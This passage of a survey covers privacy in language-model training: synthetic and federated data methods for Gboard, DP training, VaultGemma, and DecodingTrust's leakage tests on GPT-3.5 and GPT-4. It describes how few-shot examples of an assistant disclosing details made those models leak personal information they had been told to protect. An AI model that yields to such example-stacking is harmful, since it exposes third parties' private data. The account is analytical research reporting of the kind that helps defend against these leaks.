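Another objection to the experiments is that a good score shows little about learning from sensitive data if the "private" test data resembles the public data. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that Leonard Berrada and co-authors later found that publicly pre-trained models did well on private medical images. But Berrada and co-authors did not train models privately from scratch, so their results cannot show how much the public data helped.

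Wang and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing web addresses in C4's news portion with Stack Overflow post identifiers, and found no matches. This check would miss a post copied onto another site, and it did not cover LaMDA's own training data. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that 12.5% of that data was code documents from programming sites, including question-and-answer sites. They do not name Stack Overflow, but it is the best-known site of that kind, so LaMDA had quite possibly been trained on some of the posts treated as private.

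That would make LaMDA a better teacher in this test than it would be for real private messages. The value of ε would also be wrong for the affected users, because the calculation assumes that the public model did not depend on their posts. The main accuracy result is less likely to be affected, since most of the gain came from news text without a teacher, though even those runs used LaMDA's tokenizer.

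### From selecting text to generating it

Google researchers, including Zheng Xu from the federated study, soon tried a simpler approach for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that distillation and matching both require substantial changes to the existing training process. They changed only the pre-training text. They asked a large model, PaLM 2-S, to select C4 texts on subjects people might discuss on their phones, rewrite some of them as chats, and invent conversations between people of various ages. They consider the model public because its training data contains no text from Gboard users' phones, and they treat the wider privacy objection as a separate topic.

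Before any private training, training on the new text raised next-word accuracy on real users' typing from 11.8% to 14.5% in the United States and from 4.4% to 5.3% in India, relative gains of 22.8% and 19.0%. The advantage shrank during private training. In the United States, the new model reached 17% accuracy in about 600 rounds, compared with 1,100 for the old one. In India, the two models ended with roughly the same accuracy. In a live test of the new model, American users modified 0.64% fewer words and typed 0.11% faster.

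Wu and colleagues also revived selection. They kept texts whose probability under a language model did not fall after the model was privately trained. This comparison is a closer measure of what is distinctive about users' writing than a high score alone. The selection cut the text from 166 GB to 32 GB and raised accuracy before private training from 14.5% to 15.1%.

Other researchers replaced private training on phones with training on synthetic text at the server. In *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), each phone counts how many of its own texts are closest to each synthetic text and adds noise to the counts. The server keeps the synthetic texts with the highest counts, varies them and repeats the process. A large model then expands the remaining texts into two million examples, and the server trains the phone model on these. At ε = 1.29, this gave 71.8% accuracy on job-related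 text, compared with 70.3% for DP-FTRL, and used about a hundredth as much communication per round.

The test was unfavourable to DP-FTRL because the noise was spread across only 1,250 clients. Training on public and synthetic text alone, with no private data, already gave 70.2%. The private texts also came from C4, which may have been in the large model's training data.

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of overlap by using a benchmark of parliamentary records and biology abstracts from April 2023 onwards. Researchers can restrict it to texts newer than the model they are testing. The paper's method, POPri, uses the phones' noisy scores to fine-tune the large model itself, making it more likely to produce the better-rated of two synthetic texts. On the abstracts at ε = 1, POPri closed 68% of the accuracy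 gap between fully private and non-private training. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed 52%, and private federated training closed 10%. The benchmark's texts are recent but still public, so it does not show how well the method works on text unlike anything on the web.

### What Google uses now

Google has continued to train on real typing with a descendant of DP-FTRL, but has moved the computation off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is now in production for Gboard. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers with secure hardware, which is designed to keep even the operator from reading it. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the data, so outsiders can inspect the code that adds the noise. The raw data therefore leaves the phone, but Daly and colleagues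 define federated learning by people's control over their data rather than by where the computation happens.

Collecting the data first lets the server plan which phones take part in each round. For one English model, the old system used a single phone up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new system used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, and needed 54% as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

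In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues also report a privacy budget three times smaller, but they measure it in zCDP, a variant of DP in which the Rényi divergence of each order λ is at most ρλ, for a constant ρ. The value of ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which corresponds to a fall in ε from about 6.0 to 3.3 when δ is one in a million.

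The guarantee now also depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure processors have known weaknesses. The largest model Google has trained on the system is still small, at 10 million parameters, which is about the limit Wang and colleagues described for phone models in 2023.

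## 2023 and after: DecodingTrust's tests of what GPT models leak

DataLens and the federated study limit what a model can learn about individuals in its training data. In DecodingTrust, released in June 2023, Wang and colleagues instead tested finished models from the outside. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxic language and fairness. The three privacy tests cover personal details in the training data, details that someone enters in a conversation, and requests to pass on a secret. Both models are now old, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

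### Email addresses in the training data

The first test uses emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. More than 600,000 of them are public and form part of the Pile, a text collection used to train the open GPT-Neo models. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so Wang and colleagues assumed it also included the Enron emails. They used about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses because these follow a fixed format.

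In one version of the test, the models received the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that precede an email address in the original message. GPT-3.5 continued with the right address in up to 5.23% of cases and GPT-4 in up to 3.97%. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) had reported up to 8.80% for the larger of the two GPT-Neo models in the comparison. Wang and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lower because their chat training led them to reply that the text was incomplete. If so, the lower scores do not show that these models had memorised less.

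In the other version, the models received the owner's name, sometimes after examples of other people's names and email addresses. When five examples shared the target's domain (the part after the @ sign), GPT-4 gave the right address up to 48.19% of the time. With examples from other domains, neither model got above 0.52%. With one example from the target's domain, GPT-3.5 succeeded 30.06% of the time when the request was a terse label, but 7.48% when it was a full sentence.

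Wang and colleagues conclude that even one example from the right domain makes the models "highly vulnerable" to leaking private training data.

### How much of the 48% is guesswork

Many work addresses are easy to guess. If Ann Lee and Raj Patel use "alee" and "rpatel" at the same company, their colleague Tom Fox is probably "tfox". Huang and colleagues had already measured how well such guessing works, using a simple rule that finds the most common format among the examples and applies it to the target's name. The rule uses no language model and no training data. The table compares it with the language models when the domain is known, on nearly the same set of addresses. The GPT figures are for the best of four prompt formats.

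| Examples from the same domain | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.77% | 5.01% | 21.28% | 15.75% |
| 1 | 30.54% | 30.85% | 32.71% | 42.90% |
| 5 | 37.06% | 44.47% | 48.19% | 46.85% |

With five examples, GPT-4 beat the rule by only 1.3 points, or about 45 addresses. Its average over the four prompt formats was 46.0%, slightly below the rule. With one example, it was ten points behind, mainly because it often got the domain wrong. It got the part before the @ sign right 42.07% of the time, almost exactly as often as the rule.

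GPT-4 clearly outperforms the rule only when there are no examples. The rule must then use a default format, usually first initial plus surname, whereas a language model may have learned which format a particular company uses. The model would also have learned this from training data, but knowing a company's format is different from memorizing one person's address.

Huang and colleagues list the rule beside the GPT-Neo results, but Wang and colleagues leave it out when they compare GPT-4 with GPT-Neo. They suggest that GPT-4 scores higher partly because larger models memorise more, but better guessing would also raise its score. They also suggest that a correct domain helps the model find the memorised address. A simpler explanation is that examples from the same company show the model the company's address format.

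GPT-4 may still have recalled some addresses, since it and the rule may have got different ones right. For GPT-Neo, Huang and colleagues counted the correct answers that followed none of 28 common formats, and with five examples they found only 17 among 1,200 correct answers. Wang and colleagues report no such count for GPT-4.

How often an address appears in the Enron emails also helps to separate recall from guessing, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The addresses that GPT-Neo recovered from the preceding 200 tokens had a median frequency of 30, compared with 6 for the whole set. Those it recovered from five examples in the same domain had a median of 7, which is about what guessing would produce.

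Huang and colleagues also ran a control with addresses that were not in GPT-Neo's training data. Using a prompt that imitated an email header and gave no domain, they recovered 1.24% of the addresses in the training data and 0.19% of the control addresses. GPT-Neo had therefore memorised some addresses, but an attacker who knew only a name could extract few of them. Wang and colleagues could not reliably run this control on GPT-4 without knowing its training data.

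The test with preceding text is thus better evidence of memorisation than the 48% figure, but the attack it simulates is less useful. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found the text before a public email address can read the address in the same source.

### Later evidence on memorisation

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined guessing more broadly in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. They tested, in 32 languages, three multilingual models with public training data and up to 13 billion parameters. For each email address or phone number, they measured how much of it the prompt already contained.

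Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses. The prompt and address overlapped by 90% on average when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. The model almost never succeeded when the overlap was below half. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a near-identical number in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Strong clues also let the model complete addresses that were not in its training data.

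Luo and colleagues then asked for email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of the largest model's answers were real, a total of 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info".

They conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimate the privacy risk. That is a fair criticism of the 48% figure, but the conclusion is less certain for language models in general. Larger models tend to memorise more, and the largest tested here is small by current standards. The method also excludes any address that closely resembles text in the prompt, even if the model had memorised it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) includes samples of memorised email addresses extracted from GPT-2 XL, which has only about 1.5 billion parameters.

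### Personal details and secrets in a conversation

DecodingTrust's second test puts the personal details in the conversation. Wang and colleagues used 18 types of detail, including phone numbers, passwords and credit card numbers, and generated most of them randomly. They told the model to protect personal information, gave it details about several people, and then asked for one person's details. They repeated this 100 times for each type and condition.

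GPT-4 withheld all 18 types of personal information when instructed to, so this result does not show that it protects them by default. GPT-3.5 had the same instruction but still gave out several types, including phone numbers and passwords. Adding examples of refusals did not fully stop the leaks.

Wang and colleagues then added examples in which the assistant answered such requests. After one example, GPT-3.5 leaked every type of detail and GPT-4 began to leak email addresses and phone numbers. After three, both models leaked everything. GPT-4 followed the instruction to protect the details more closely than GPT-3.5 did, but it also followed the examples that contradicted that instruction.

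The models protected strings of digits better than strings of letters, even when both were made-up codes. This protection seems to have depended partly on what the data looked like, not only on how sensitive it was. Social Security numbers were the hardest to extract, possibly because OpenAI had trained the models specifically to protect them.

The test assumes that an attacker can question the model in a context that contains another user's details. This could be true of an assistant that works with shared documents, but it is not true of an ordinary private chat.

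The third test measures whether a model answers that it would pass on a secret. Wang and colleagues combined 17 expressions for confidentiality with eight events, such as a divorce, a layoff or a surprise party, and asked in three ways whether the model would tell someone else. GPT-4 leaked secrets shared "confidentially" but not those shared "in confidence". Moving "confidentially" from before the verb to after it could also stop the leak. Overall, GPT-4 leaked more often than GPT-3.5. Neither model answered yes in any run when asked whether telling the other person would be appropriate.

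These results partly reflect how the models interpreted the question. GPT-4 sometimes took a "can you inform" question as a request to write the message, and Wang and colleagues counted its draft as a leak. The secret was already in the prompt, so the reply revealed nothing new to the person who wrote the prompt. The test shows how readily the models passed on a secret, but not that the secret reached anyone who shouldn't have known it.

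### Which leaks DP training can prevent

DecodingTrust cites neither DataLens nor the federated study, so Wang and colleagues do not connect it to them. But the three tests help show which leaks DP training could prevent.

DP training applies only to the first test. With a small ε, a model is very unlikely to reproduce a random password that appears in a single record. But DP training might hardly change the 48% result, because a model can still learn general patterns, such as the usual formats of work addresses, and the simple rule reaches 47% with only a format and a few examples. A model can therefore score high on that test and still have a strong privacy guarantee.

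In the second test, the personal details are in the model's input, so it can copy them exactly no matter how it was trained. Wang and colleagues cite separate methods that protect the data in the prompt by applying DP when the model answers. These methods suit questions whose answers draw on many people's records, but they don't help an assistant that should give a phone number to one colleague and withhold it from another, because DP hides any answer that depends on a single record, regardless of who asks.

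The third test requires judging who should know what, which differential privacy does not specify. A developer would need other safeguards, such as access controls or training the model to recognise confidential information.

The first test is also relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' objection to "public" data, since it checks for personal details that a public model may have memorised. This risk was probably small in the federated study, because the phone models received only LaMDA's tokenizer and its scores on public web text.

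### A language model trained with DP from the start

To protect the people in the public text as well, Google researchers applied DP to all of a language model's training. The model, VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), has 1 billion parameters and was the largest openly released language model trained entirely with DP at the time. They used DP-SGD with batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Noise that can hide one sequence has much less effect on the average in a batch that large than in a small batch.

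The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, but it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Adding the bounds for each copy gives an ε of 14 for a one-sequence document that appears seven times. If an email address appeared in 30 sequences, the bound would be 60, which guarantees almost nothing. Repeated text, which is the easiest to memorise, therefore gets the least protection. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google built without DP.

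In practice, the model did better than these bounds suggest. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, while every Gemma model trained without DP had reproduced some of its training text. The result is strong evidence against word-for-word copying, but the experiment did not test whether the model can reveal a short detail in different words.

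The privacy protection makes the model much less accurate. Sinha and colleagues say it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The table compares it with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
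| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The gap with Gemma 3 is widest on general knowledge. DP may be part of the reason, since the training algorithm treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a personal detail. But the two models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

A model like this could replace LaMDA as the teacher in a system like the one in the federated study. The people in the teacher's training data would then have some formal protection too, though the phone model would probably learn less from a weaker teacher.

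### Wang's publications since 2024

Wang does not appear to have published research on privacy since the federated study came out at a conference in 2024. That paper is the last with a privacy-related title in dblp's *Boxin Wang* publication list, which runs to March 2026. The closest later work is a 2024 poster on security flaws in applications built on language models. Most of Wang's other recent papers are about making models more capable, for example at looking up information, interpreting images or reasoning. The only 2026 paper on the ACL Anthology's *Boxin Wang* page is about training models to handle inputs of up to 4 million tokens.
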